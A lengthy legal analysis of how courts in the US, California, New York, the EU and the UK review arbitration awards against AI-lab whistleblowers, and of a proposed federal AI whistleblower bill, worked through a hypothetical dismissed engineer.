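The engineer has no union, and the FAA governs the engineer's arbitration clause. The Supreme Court held in Hall Street that the grounds in section 10 are exclusive, so the public-policy exception may no longer apply to an award under that clause. The Eleventh Circuit held in Frazier v. CitiFinancial (2010) that neither public policy nor manifest disregard is still a ground for setting an award aside.

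Other courts have left the question open. In Acorda, the Second Circuit noted that its own decisions were inconsistent and that trial judges disagreed, then assumed for that appeal that the exception survives. Trial judges in New York still take it seriously. In September 2025 one called the question "close" before upholding an $18 million award over a deal to distribute water filters, according to *Judge Upholds $18M Arbitration Award In Filter Co. Dispute* (Simson, 2025). The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have settled the point for an individual employee's contract.

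The better view is that the exception survives, at least for an award that orders someone to do what the law forbids. It comes from the older rule that courts will not enforce an illegal contract, not from a power to review arbitrators, and section 2 of the FAA preserves the defences that apply to any contract. Breyer treats the award as the parties' contract, so a judge who could not enforce a written promise to break the law should not have to enforce the same promise when an arbitrator writes it. Confirming the award would also turn the illegal order into a judgment of the court.

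Following Breyer's comparison, a judge can test an award by asking whether the two sides could lawfully have agreed to the same result after the dispute began.

### An award that gets the law wrong

Suppose the arbitrator finds that the engineer's email of 2 February contributed to the dismissal, but rejects the claim because "section 1102.5 protects only reports to government agencies". That is plainly wrong, because the statute has covered reports to supervisors since January 2014, and the error costs the engineer $1.9 million.

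A federal court will almost certainly let the award stand. The arbitration clause gave the arbitrator the job of interpreting the statute, so the arbitrator did not exceed their powers. A challenge under the Ninth Circuit's version of manifest disregard fails because the arbitrator misstated the law rather than knowingly ignoring it.

The public policy argument looks weak, even though section 1102.5 explicitly forbids this dismissal, because the award itself does not break that law. It only leaves the engineer without compensation, and the engineer could lawfully have agreed to drop the claim for nothing. If upholding an unlawful dismissal were enough to violate public policy, every legal error in a whistleblower case would justify vacatur, and judges would be doing the full legal review that Hall Street ruled out.

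### An award that finds retaliation and pays nothing

Now suppose the arbitrator finds that the lab retaliated but awards no money. The reasons decide whether the engineer has a case.

If the arbitrator writes that the engineer soon found a better-paid job and that the shares had become worthless, the award rests on findings of fact, which a judge has to accept. If the arbitrator writes, "The statute entitles the engineer to lost pay, but people in this industry are paid too much already", the engineer could argue manifest disregard in the Ninth Circuit. That argument would fail in Texas under the Fifth Circuit's rule. If the award gives no reasons, the engineer would need the hearing record to show that the arbitrator knew the law and ignored it.

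A federal court may uphold an award even when it omits a remedy that the statute requires. In DiRussa v. Dean Witter Reynolds (1997), arbitrators found that a brokerage had discriminated against an employee because of his age, but did not award him the lawyers' fees that the statute required. The Second Circuit upheld the award because he had never told the arbitrators that the fees were mandatory. An AI lab employee should therefore give the arbitrator a written list of the remedies the statutes provide, noting which ones are mandatory.

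The public-policy argument is weaker. A ban on retaliation does not set how much money every victim must receive, just as patent law in Acorda did not require full repayment of the royalties. The engineer could also have legally settled for an admission and no money.

### An award that forbids reports to regulators

Suppose instead that the arbitrator rejects the engineer's claim, accepts the lab's counterclaim for breach of a confidentiality agreement, and orders the engineer not to discuss the test results with anyone, "including any public authority".

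The lab and the engineer could not lawfully have agreed to the terms of this award. An SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to its staff, and expressly covers enforcing a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 bars a frontier developer from enforcing a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, and section 1102.5 forbids employers to enforce policies that stop employees from reporting suspected lawbreaking to agencies. These legal texts establish an explicit policy, and the award itself violates it. In W.R. Grace the company could pay the men and still obey the court order, whereas the engineer cannot obey this award and still use the right to report.

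The order has a good chance of being set aside even where courts have abandoned manifest disregard as a general doctrine. In George Watts v. Tiffany (2001), the Seventh Circuit kept the doctrine for awards that direct the parties to break the law. The Ninth Circuit did something similar after Hall Street in Comedy Club v. Improv West, where it set aside part of an award that stopped a company from opening comedy clubs across much of the country, because California law makes most such bans void. Disputing's *2009 Developments in Arbitration* notes that the court treated manifest disregard as shorthand for exceeding the arbitrator's powers.

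The engineer would still have to show that those laws apply. In Matthews v. NFL Management Council (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld an arbitrator's order that Bruce Matthews, a retired NFL player, stop seeking workers' compensation under California law. His contract specified Tennessee law. The court rejected his argument that the order violated California's policy of protecting injured workers, because he had not shown that California's system covered him.

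A lab could use the same reasoning to argue that the engineer's information had nothing to do with securities, that SB 53 does not cover the engineer's job, and that section 1102.5 protects employees, while the engineer no longer works there. The SEC's rule protects individuals, not only employees, so the engineer's position would be strongest if the email said that the lab had misled its investors.

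A judge would probably strike out only the words about public authorities. The rest of the order, including a ban on speaking to journalists, would be much more likely to survive, since neither California statute protects disclosures to the press. Federal courts can review some interim orders before the arbitration ends, so an engineer who receives a temporary ban like the one on Sarah Wynn-Williams should challenge it within three months. Wynn-Williams challenged hers after taking part in the arbitration for more than a year.

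### Which court can hear the request

The FAA sets rules for awards but does not by itself allow a federal court to hear a dispute about one. The case needs another basis for federal jurisdiction, usually a claim under federal law or opponents from different states with more than $75,000 at stake.

Denise Badgerow, a financial adviser, lost an arbitration over her dismissal in which she had relied partly on federal law. She asked a Louisiana state court to vacate the award, alleging fraud, and her opponents moved the case to federal court. In Badgerow v. Walters (2022), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that the federal court had no jurisdiction. A federal court deciding whether it can hear a free-standing request to confirm or vacate an award may look only at the request itself, which usually raises a contract dispute, and not at the federal claims the arbitrator decided.

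On 14 May 2026, in Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties, the Court dealt with a different sequence, in which the employee sued in federal court before the arbitration. Adrian Jules worked at the Chateau Marmont hotel in Los Angeles until 2020. He sued in New York under federal and state discrimination laws, and the judge paused the lawsuit for arbitration. The arbitrator rejected all his claims and, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Supreme Court rules federal courts retain jurisdiction over post-arbitration FAA motions* (2026), awarded the employer about $34,500 in sanctions. When the employer asked the New York judge to confirm the award, Jules argued that the judge no longer had the authority to do so because of Badgerow.

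Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for a unanimous Court, disagreed. The judge had authority over the original federal claims, and "nothing in the FAA eliminated that jurisdiction while the parties arbitrated" (quoted in National Law Review's *SCOTUS Settles Federal Jurisdiction Question When Claims Are Stayed Under the FAA*, 2026). She also relied on Smith v. Spizzirri (2024), which requires a federal judge to pause a lawsuit, not dismiss it, if a party asks for a pause. According to the College of Commercial Arbitrators' *Feliu Case Summaries June 2026* (2026), she reasoned that the pause exists so that the same court can supervise the arbitration to its end.

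For the invented engineer, which court can set the award aside therefore depends largely on events before the arbitration. At the private lab, the engineer has only state-law claims. If the engineer and the lab are both citizens of California, a federal judge has no authority over the award, and the request to set it aside goes to a California court. If the engineer had moved permanently to Oregon before making that request, a federal judge could probably hear it, because the engineer and the lab would be citizens of different states.

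At the listed lab, an engineer who sued in federal court under SOX and added the state claims could return to the same judge after the arbitrator had decided the state claims. If the judge confirmed the award, though, the arbitrator's findings could defeat the SOX claim, as happened to Karl Hansen. Mondaq's *SCOTUS Confirms Federal Courts Retain Jurisdiction After Staying A Case Pending Arbitration* advises parties who want to keep a federal forum to ask for a pause instead of accepting a dismissal. An engineer who sues only under state law and agrees to a dismissal would probably have to start again in a state court.

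## Asking a California court to set the award aside

If the engineer and the private lab are both citizens of California, the engineer has to ask a California court to set the award aside. The California Arbitration Act lists much the same grounds for doing so as the FAA. But California judges treat some legal errors as exceeding the arbitrator's powers, if the errors deprive an employee of a right that no contract can take away.

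### Why a plainly wrong award usually stands

The California Supreme Court's *Moncharsh v. Heily & Blase* (1992) is the leading case. Philip Moncharsh was a lawyer whose contract gave his firm 80% of the fee from any client who followed him when he left. Six clients followed him, and an arbitrator enforced the split for five of them, though Moncharsh argued that it broke the professional rules for lawyers.

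By five votes to two, the court refused to review that ruling. Chief Justice Malcolm Lucas held that a judge cannot correct an arbitrator's errors of fact or law, even if the error is obvious from the award and causes substantial injustice. People who agree to arbitrate accept the risk of a mistake in return for a quick, final decision, and the Legislature left legal error off its list of grounds for setting an award aside. Unless the contract requires the arbitrator to follow the law, the arbitrator may decide by general ideas of fairness.

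Justice Joyce Kennard objected that the rule would make judges impose results they knew to be unjust, because confirming an award turns it into a court judgment. Her objection is strongest where one side had no real choice about arbitrating. Lucas's reasoning depends on a voluntary bargain, and that description fits poorly when a job applicant accepts the clause by ticking a box.

Lucas did allow a court to review an award if treating it as final "would be inconsistent with the protection of a party's statutory rights". He added that judges should be reluctant to do so without "an explicit legislative expression of public policy", and he found none in the lawyers' rules that Moncharsh relied on.

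### Rights that an employee cannot sign away

This exception first helped an employer in the California Supreme Court's *Board of Education v. Round Valley Teachers Assn* (1996). A school district had declined to renew the contract of Kurt Gritts, a probationary teacher. The union's agreement entitled him to reasons and an appeal, and an arbitrator ordered the district to provide them. But a state statute let districts drop probationary teachers without giving a reason. The court unanimously set the award aside because the arbitrator had enforced terms the statute did not allow the district to agree to.

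In *Pearson Dental Supplies v. Superior Court* (2010), the California Supreme Court ruled for an employee. Luis Turcios, a janitor, was 67 when Pearson dismissed him on 31 January 2006. He sued for age discrimination on 2 October that year. Pearson defended the lawsuit for more than four months before its lawyer mentioned an arbitration agreement, which required employees to start arbitration within a year. After the judge sent the case to arbitration, Pearson argued that Turcios had missed the deadline, and the arbitrator agreed in a brief letter.

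The arbitrator was wrong because a California statute pauses such a deadline when the employee sues and resumes it 30 days after a court's final order to arbitrate. Turcios had used about eight months of his year when he sued, which left about four. Even on the company's earliest date, the deadline resumed running on 12 May 2007, and he began the arbitration by 13 June.

By four votes to three, the court set the award aside. Justice Carlos Moreno reasoned that the law against age discrimination protects the public as well as the worker, so an employee cannot waive it in advance. An arbitrator exceeds their powers if a legal error deprives an employee of any hearing on the merits of a discrimination claim or a claim "based on other unwaivable statutory rights". Moreno also pointed out that California lets parties with bargaining power write full review for legal error into their contracts,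 while an employee on standard terms would get no such review without this rule. Justice Marvin Baxter, dissenting, objected that the majority was turning arbitration into litigation.

Moreno declined to decide whether courts can review every legal error in such a case. He noted that this arbitrator had misread the rules for bringing the claim, not the law governing the claim itself.

The California Supreme Court's *Richey v. Autonation, Inc* (2015) shows how much that distinction matters. Avery Richey worked at a Toyota dealership and took medical leave for a back injury. The dealership warned him that staff could not do other work while on leave, and dismissed him after an employee it sent saw him sweeping and hanging a sign at the seafood restaurant he had just opened. The arbitrator rejected his claim, partly on the ground that an employer may dismiss someone it honestly believes is abusing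 medical leave. California courts had not settled whether that defence exists.

The appeal court set the award aside, but the Supreme Court unanimously restored it. Justice Ming Chin wrote that even if the arbitrator had erred on the law, the error did not harm Richey, because the arbitrator had also found that he was fired for breaking the rule on outside work. The court has therefore not decided what happens when an arbitrator misreads the law behind an unwaivable claim and the employee loses only for that reason.

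### Whether whistleblower claims qualify

Employees probably cannot waive their rights under section 1102.5 in advance. Under Armendariz, this depends on whether the Legislature created the right for the public's benefit. In Green, the California Supreme Court described section 1102.5 as reflecting a broad public interest in encouraging employees to report unlawful acts. The section also forbids employers to adopt rules that stop staff from making such reports, and this ban would have little effect if a contract could cancel the protection. The same court's decision in Little also supports this conclusion, because it treated claims of dismissal in violation of public policy as ones employees cannot waive.

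The argument for section 1107.1, SB 53's ban on retaliation, is at least as strong. It protects warnings about catastrophic danger to the public and expressly forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, but engineers outside the safety team have no rights under it. No California appellate court appears to have decided whether either section meets the test in Pearson Dental.

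Even when a right is unwaivable, an employee can settle a claim under it once the employer has acted. Proskauer's *Castelo v. Xceed Fin. Credit Union* (2023) describes an employee who signed two releases about six weeks before her job ended. She argued that they could not cover her dismissal because it had not yet taken effect. California does not let a company excuse itself from future violations, but the arbitrator enforced the releases and the courts upheld the award. If the lab had told the engineer on 6 March 2026 of a dismissal taking effect on 13 March, a release signed on 9 March might well cover it.

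### What dismissed employees have won and lost

Recent whistleblowers who lost on the facts have failed to overturn their awards. In *Kabiling v. Lithia Motors* (2021), a California Court of Appeal case, an employee sued for discrimination and retaliation under section 1102.5. According to Midpage's *Kabiling v. Lithia Motors*, the arbitrator heard ten witnesses over three days and found that the company had acted because of her performance. She could not identify a statutory ground for setting the award aside, and the appeal court upheld it.

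Employers won in other cases too. In October 2023 the Los Angeles County Superior Court proposed to confirm an award against Jane Maher, who had brought retaliation claims under section 1102.5 and the state's workplace safety law. CDF Labor Law (2021) describes a restaurant worker who said he lost his job for opposing sexual harassment. The arbitrator found that he had threatened a colleague. He argued that the award violated public policy, but the employer won.

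Employees have done better when the award itself enforced something illegal. Richard Brown worked for more than ten years at TGS, a firm that trades shares by computer, and much of his pay came as deferred bonuses. After TGS dismissed him in 2016, he asked a court to declare that he could work for a competitor. He attached to his filing a draft severance agreement that revealed the firm's clients and its bonus formula. According to Justia's *Brown v. TGS Management Co., LLC*, the arbitrator ruled for TGS without a full hearing, accepting the firm's argument that he had forfeited two bonuses by disclosing this information.

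In 2020 the appeal court reversed the judgment confirming that award. Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that stops a person from working in a lawful profession. *California Court of Appeal Extends the Reach of Section 16600* (2020) explains that TGS had promised not to enforce its noncompete clause, but the court found its confidentiality terms so broad that they had the same effect. Littler's *Rare Occurrence California Court Overturns Arbitrator's Award* notes that Brown's supposed breach was a filing made to start the arbitration.

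Brown is the closest precedent for an AI employee whom an arbitrator punishes for disclosing something, but appeal courts have not applied the exception consistently. In SingerLewak v. Gantman (2015), an accountant also challenged an award that enforced limits on competing. The appeal court treated any mistake by the arbitrator as an ordinary error of law and let the award stand.

Courts have also corrected awards that gave an employer money it was not legally entitled to. *Appealing adverse arbitration awards* (Posner and Serlin, 2025) discusses Ling v. P.F. Chang's (2016), in which an arbitrator ordered an employee to pay the restaurant's legal fees after she lost an overtime claim. The trial court struck out the fees because the Labor Code barred them, and the appeal court agreed. An engineer who lost a claim under section 1102.5 and was ordered to pay the lab's legal fees could make a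 similar argument, since that section allows fees only for employees who win.

A California court may be able to review an arbitrator's error that favours the employer, because the Legislature made employees' protection against retaliation unwaivable. It gave employers no equivalent protection against large awards, so review can look lopsided. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide for employers, criticizes a California court for letting an award of punitive damages stand although the arbitrator cited no evidence for it.

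### Bias and missing disclosures

An employee can also challenge the arbitrator's neutrality. California requires arbitrators to disclose anything that might make a reasonable person doubt their impartiality, and Posner and Serlin note that the two sides cannot waive the right to disqualify an arbitrator under those rules. In FCM Investments v. Grove Pham (2023), an appeal court set aside an award because the arbitrator had judged a witness's credibility by her English. The ruling could matter to an engineer who speaks English as a second language and whose case depends on being believed.

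The new arbitration may end the same way, though. Honeycutt, a former JPMorgan Chase employee, had an award in the bank's favor set aside in 2018 because the arbitrator had not disclosed taking other cases that involved the bank's lawyers. A second arbitrator also ruled for the bank. An appeal court refused to set aside the second award, according to *Honeycutt Appendix E* (2026), a filing with the U.S. Supreme Court. The judges found that the new arbitrator had no duty to disclose relationships with people unconnected to the case.

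### When the contract names the FAA

Even when the FAA governs the clause, a California court normally uses California's procedures, including its rules for reviewing awards. On that basis, the California Supreme Court held in Cable Connection v. DIRECTV (2008) that parties can agree to have a judge review an award for legal error, although the U.S. Supreme Court had just ruled that out under the FAA in Hall Street.

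This makes it hard to argue that the FAA overrides Pearson Dental in state court. A contract can still expressly adopt the FAA's procedures. In Victrola 89 v. Jaman Properties 8 (2020), an appeal court held that a clause placing its "enforcement" under the FAA adopted those procedures for a motion to compel arbitration.

OpenAI's agreement places "this Agreement and the arbitration proceedings" under the FAA. The company would argue that this wording brings in section 10 of the FAA, and that section 10's narrower grounds for setting aside an award replace California's. The engineer could answer that the wording does not cover a judge's review, which happens after the arbitration proceedings have ended, and that a court should read an unclear term against the company that wrote it. The engineer could also argue that a standard employment contract cannot remove the review that protects an unwaivable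 right. The company would reply that the FAA overrides any such limit. The California Supreme Court does not appear to have settled the question.

The agreement also requires the arbitrator to apply the law that governs the claims, but that term won't let the engineer challenge the award for legal error. Richey's contract had similar wording, and the court held that it did not entitle him to that kind of review. To get it, an engineer would need enough bargaining power to negotiate a term stating that a court may vacate the award for errors of law, and California's rules would also have to apply.

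Federal judges, by contrast, apply the FAA's grounds unless the contract clearly chooses a state's rules for review, and a general statement that California law governs is usually not enough. A party who wants California's rules also has to ask for them in time. According to Posner and Serlin, Dimitrios Biller, the former Toyota lawyer, lost the right to argue for them because he had not raised the point in the trial court.

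If the engineer at the listed lab returns to the federal judge who has the SOX claim, that judge will probably apply the FAA. The engineer could then argue manifest disregard, which California does not recognise, but could not rely on Pearson Dental. The engineer could keep the California rules by suing separately in state court on the state claims, but would then have to run two cases, and a final judgment in one might block the other.

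### Delaware law and section 925

OpenAI's fallback to Delaware's arbitration statute should rarely matter, because the FAA covers almost any employment contract at an AI lab. But if a California judge declined to apply the FAA's review rules, OpenAI might argue that Delaware's rules apply instead of California's. Delaware's grounds for setting aside an award resemble the federal ones, and its courts do not appear to have an equivalent of Pearson Dental.

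The engineer can invoke section 925 of the California Labor Code. It bars employers from requiring someone who mainly lives and works in California to agree, as a condition of employment, to a term that would deprive them of the substantive protection of California law in a dispute that arises there. The employee can have such a term declared void, and a court may award them legal fees for enforcing the section. The section covers arbitration as well as lawsuits, and applies to contracts signed or changed from 2017 onward.

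The engineer would have to persuade a judge that wider review of an award is a substantive protection, not a procedural one. The argument is reasonable, because the Pearson Dental rule exists to enforce the underlying right. However, Section 925 does not protect an employee whose own lawyer negotiated the choice of law or place of hearing, which is a real possibility for someone with a $400,000 salary. It also does little against a contract's choice of the FAA, which is federal law and already applies in California.

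The section also bars terms that would make a California employee arbitrate outside the state, such as a clause in a lab's contract requiring a hearing in Texas.

### Deadlines and objections

A party asking a California court to set an award aside must file and serve the request within 100 days after receiving a signed copy of the award. If the engineer received it on 16 August 2027, the last day would be 24 November, eight days after the FAA deadline. Delaware allows 90 days, until 14 November, which is a Sunday. Since the two sides may disagree about which rules apply, the engineer would be safer filing and serving everything by Friday 12 November.

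The engineer may have much less time if the lab first asks the court to confirm the award. A response to that request is normally due within 10 days, so if the lab served it on 3 September, the engineer's objections would be due on 13 September. In Law Finance Group v. Key (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a judge can excuse a missed 100-day deadline in some circumstances, for example if the winner's conduct caused the delay, but relying on that would be reckless.

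The engineer must also have raised the objection during the arbitration. Moncharsh could still argue in court that the fee term was illegal because he had told the arbitrator so. Lucas warned that a party who stays silent until the result and then complains of illegality has lost the right to raise it. If the lab asks an arbitrator to forbid all disclosure of the test results, the engineer should object in writing that the law protects reports to public authorities, and repeat the objection in the trial court.

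### The three invented awards in a California court

The result most likely to change is that of the award that wrongly limited section 1102.5 to reports to government agencies.

In a California court, the engineer would argue that the arbitrator's error defeated an unwaivable claim just as completely as the missed deadline defeated Turcios's. The lab would answer that the arbitrator held a hearing and misread the law governing the claim, which is the kind of error Moreno set apart. The engineer has the stronger argument on harm. Richey lost because the arbitrator had found a lawful reason for his dismissal, whereas this arbitrator found that the email played a part in the dismissal and rejected the claim only because of the error. But no California Supreme Court decision goes as far as the engineer would need, and a judge could reasonably rule either way.

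The argument would be stronger if the arbitrator had made the same mistake when ruling on the lab's early motion, before hearing any witnesses, because the engineer would then have had no hearing on why the lab ended the job. The argument would probably fail if the arbitrator had also found that the lab would have eliminated the job anyway, because that finding would support the award even without the error.

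If an arbitrator finds retaliation but awards no money, and writes that people in the industry are paid too much, the award is harder to attack in California because the engineer cannot argue manifest disregard of the law there. The best substitute is an argument based on Ahdout v. Hekmatjah (2013), which Posner and Serlin also discuss. In that case, a statute required an unlicensed contractor to repay everything he had received. The arbitrator refused to order full repayment, and the appeal court set the award aside. The engineer would have to show that the whistleblower statutes require compensation as firmly as that statute required repayment, but their wording is less strict.

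An award that pays the engineer nothing and doesn't explain why is easier to challenge in California court than in federal court, because Armendariz requires written findings. Moreno criticised the letter in Turcios's case for not explaining its conclusion. The engineer would still need to persuade the judge that the missing explanation caused harm.

A federal or California court should strike the award's ban on the engineer speaking to "any public authority", but the grounds are clearer in California. Section 1102.5 and, for covered employees, section 1107.1 provide the explicit legislative policy that Moncharsh requires, and in Brown the court refused to uphold an award that enforced illegal confidentiality terms. A California judge does not have to decide whether the federal public-policy exception survived Hall Street. California's statute also lets a judge correct an award by removing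 the part that exceeds the arbitrator's powers, if the rest of the decision can stand without it.

The engineer could even use Brown to challenge the part of the order that covers everyone else. If the order barred the engineer from using or discussing anything learned about testing models for dangerous abilities, it might keep the engineer from taking a similar job at another lab. A judge could then find that it worked as a ban on competing, although a narrower order protecting the test results would probably survive.

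On appeal, the judges decide for themselves whether an award violates an unwaivable right or public policy, so an engineer who lost in the trial court on a question of law can have it decided again.

### New York's narrower exception

New York courts set an award aside on public-policy grounds only if a statute or a settled rule of case law absolutely forbids the arbitrator to decide the matter or grant the relief, and only if they can see the conflict without lengthy fact-finding. In Sprinzen v. Nomberg (1979), the state's highest court upheld an award that enforced a five-year ban on competing against a union's former employee. A California court would be very unlikely to do the same after Brown.

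An engineer in New York would therefore probably lose a challenge to an award in which the arbitrator misread the whistleblower law. An order forbidding reports to regulators would be much easier to challenge, because section 740 of the Labor Law expressly protects reports to public bodies and the conflict would be visible in the award itself. New York's statute sets a 90-day deadline for challenging an award. If the FAA governs the contract, the state's courts also consider manifest disregard, as they did in Wien & Malkin v. Helmsley-Spear (2006), but that doctrine would not cover an honest misreading.

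## Laws and bills that make the clause unenforceable

Irish and British law voids contract terms that would keep a whistleblower from taking a statutory claim to a public tribunal, so in Dublin or London the hypothetical engineer would not have to defeat the arbitration clause or overturn an award. A bill before the U.S. Congress would give AI workers nationwide much the same protection.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

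The European Union's Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) sets minimum protections that each member state must write into its own law. Under Article 24, no one can waive those protections in an employment contract or any other agreement, "including a pre-dispute arbitration agreement".

An EU directive does not bind private companies directly, so an employee relies on the national law that implements it. In Ireland, where several American AI companies have offices, section 23 of the Protected Disclosures Act 2014 voids any term that would stop a person from bringing proceedings under the Act. In Germany, the labour courts already heard nearly all individual employment disputes regardless of the contract, so Article 24 of the directive changed little there. Article 24 matters more when an American lab gives its European staff the same contract it uses in the United States.

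The directive protects more people than SB 53 does. It covers contractors, job applicants, shareholders, volunteers and people who work for a company's suppliers, which includes testers at outside evaluation firms. It also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once employees show that they made a report and then suffered harm, courts presume retaliation unless the employer proves that it acted for another reason. Employees may also go to a journalist if the authorities have taken no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or if the public faces an imminent danger.

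The main limit is on what the employee may report. The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, consumer protection and data protection. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it, but a danger that no EU rule addresses is not covered. Member states may go further, and Ireland's Act also protects a report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered.

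### Reports about breaches of the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, has applied the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports that a company has infringed the Act. That year the EU postponed most of the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or later. The delay does not appear to have changed Article 87, but employees cannot report breaches of the postponed duties until those duties apply.

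The postponement matters less for the largest labs. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce the risks they pose to society and report serious incidents, although models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. An employee in Dublin or Paris who reports that a lab skipped those tests should therefore have protection now. The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, also runs a channel for such reports. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) calls it the world's first specialised in AI. Karl Koch, a co-author of the paper, advised on the channel.

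Many countries' whistleblower laws list the EU rules they cover, and some lists may not yet mention the AI Act. An employee could rely directly on the Act's Article 87, because an EU regulation applies without any national law. The lab could answer that Article 87 only refers to a directive, which does need one. The whistleblower laws already cover product safety, which may make this argument unnecessary, but courts have had only four months to consider the question.

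### Section 203 of the UK's Employment Rights Act

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where the directive does not apply because the United Kingdom has left the EU. The company's British staff rely instead on the Employment Rights Act 1996. Section 203 voids any term that would prevent a person from bringing a claim under the Act before an employment tribunal, the specialist court for workplace disputes. The rule covers ordinary unfair dismissal as well as whistleblowing.

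In Clyde & Co v Bates van Winkelhof (2011), the High Court refused to hold a law firm partner to the arbitration clause in her partnership agreement. Krista Bates van Winkelhof, who worked with an associated firm in Tanzania, had reported that that firm's managing partner had admitted paying bribes. After Clyde & Co expelled her, she brought a whistleblowing claim in the employment tribunal, and Clyde & Co asked the High Court to enforce the clause. The judge held that section 203 voided the clause as far as it kept her from the tribunal. In 2014 the Supreme Court confirmed that a partner like her was a "worker" protected by the whistleblowing rules.

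Section 203 allows two main exceptions. An employee can settle a claim after taking independent legal advice or through the state conciliation service, Acas. The two sides can also choose arbitration under an Acas scheme once a dispute exists, though few do. The section does not protect claims that arise outside the Act, so an arbitration clause in a share plan could still govern a contract dispute over the engineer's $1.5 million in equity. The tribunal could still count the lost equity when compensating an unfair dismissal. The lab could not avoid the Act by choosing Californian law in the contract, because section 204 applies the Act whatever law governs the employment.

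### Which warnings British law protects

Workers are protected if they reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or danger to any individual's health or safety. The health and safety category covers lawful conduct and has no minimum number of casualties, so it is wider than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

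However, the danger must be present or "likely". In Kraus v Penna (2003), a case about an expected breach of law, an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" to mean at least probable. If a tester sees a 2% chance that someone will use a model to make a pathogen, a lab could therefore argue that harm is unlikely. The tester's best reply is that the Act's test is whether people are likely to be *endangered*, and a 2% chance of a deadly epidemic is already a danger. No reported case appears to settle the point for AI.

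The disclosure must also contain information, not just an opinion. An email that said only that the results were frightening might not qualify on its own, but in Kilraine v Wandsworth (2018) the Court of Appeal accepted that context can supply the facts. The court gave the example of a worker who points at needles left lying on a hospital ward and complains about safety. An engineer who refers a manager to a particular set of test results is in a similar position.

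British law does not protect several kinds of warning that matter in AI. A company's voluntary safety promise is not a legal obligation, and the UK has no general statute on frontier models. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international pledge by releasing a model without timely safety information. To be protected, an employee who had reported only that alleged breach would have needed to link it to consumer law or to a likely danger. The Act also protects reports more readily when they go to the employer or to an official body on a government list. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, does not appear to be on that list. Disclosures to the press must meet much stricter conditions, and most self-employed contractors have no protection.

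The employee must usually show that the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal, which is harder than meeting California's contributing-factor test. But compensation is uncapped, and if the employee applies within seven days of dismissal and the claim looks likely to succeed, the tribunal can order the salary to continue until the final hearing. The employee does not have to show that money would come too late, the test that the Meta employees failed in California.

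### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover

American labs' U.S. employees would need an act of Congress to get a similar right to a public hearing. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House.

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It has no threshold for a company's revenue or computing power, so it would cover a programmer at a small start-up as well as a safety tester at OpenAI. Three kinds of report qualify:

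- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond to" a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a lapse in security that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system.

The second kind would protect warnings about lawful conduct. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a hypothetical lab that finds its new model can plan cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The lab adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could evade, misstates the test results and releases the model. Whether that breaks any law is uncertain. The damage would also be below SB 53's $1 billion threshold, and the attacks would be outside the law's definition if human criminals directed them. An employee who reported the lab's conduct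 could claim protection under the federal bill.

The employee needs only a reasonable belief, and may report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, a member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act. Bullock and Arnold note that reports to the media and watchdog groups would not be protected, and that fears of highly speculative harms probably would not be either. The bill protects only "lawful" acts, which could lead to a dispute if the employee took confidential files.

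### From the Labor Department to a jury

The bill's procedure follows SOX. The employee first files a complaint with the Labor Department. If the department issues no final decision within 180 days, and the employee has not delayed it in bad faith, the employee can sue in federal court with a right to a jury. The bill takes its rules of proof from the federal aviation whistleblower law, which uses the same contributing-factor test.

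The bill adopts that aviation law's procedures for the complaint an employee must file before suing, and that law allows only 90 days. Under those rules, the engineer dismissed on 13 March 2026 would have had to complain by 11 June. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file. An employee who relies on that figure could miss the 90-day deadline, because the six years apply only to the lawsuit. The lawsuit also has a separate three-year limit, which starts when the employee learns the relevant facts.

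An employee who won under the bill would receive reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. The largest uncertainty is how a court would treat equity. The engineer's lost year of salary would double to $800,000. If the court also treated the $1.5 million in equity as back pay, the total would be $3.8 million. If it treated the equity as an ordinary loss, the total would be $2.3 million, and if it thought the shares too speculative to value, the total would be $800,000. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to state that the doubled sum includes equity. They cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000, of which 44% to 57% is equity.

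### Whether the bill would void the clause

Under Section 3(c), no contract or condition of employment may waive or alter the bill's rights and remedies. The section applies to "any agreement requiring a covered individual to engage in arbitration" before seeking relief from the Labor Department or a court. The bill's supporters read this as a ban on forced arbitration. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, likewise tells its clients that arbitration agreements would not keep workers out of court.

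The AI bill's wording is nonetheless weaker than it could be, because it adapts the SOX ban on waiving rights but not the separate SOX sentence that invalidates agreements requiring arbitration. A lab could argue that section 3(c) stops it from demanding arbitration before a complaint, but not after the employee has gone to the Labor Department and sued. That reading is strained because it would leave the bill's right to a jury with almost no effect. The bill also names arbitration, unlike the credit repair statute in CompuCredit. An employee should win this argument, though possibly only after an appeal that takes a year or more.

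The bill also doesn't reserve this question for a judge, as the 2022 law on sexual harassment does, so a lab with a delegation provision could ask for an arbitrator to rule on section 3(c). The employee could reply that the bill voids the delegation provision too, because it is itself an agreement to arbitrate first.

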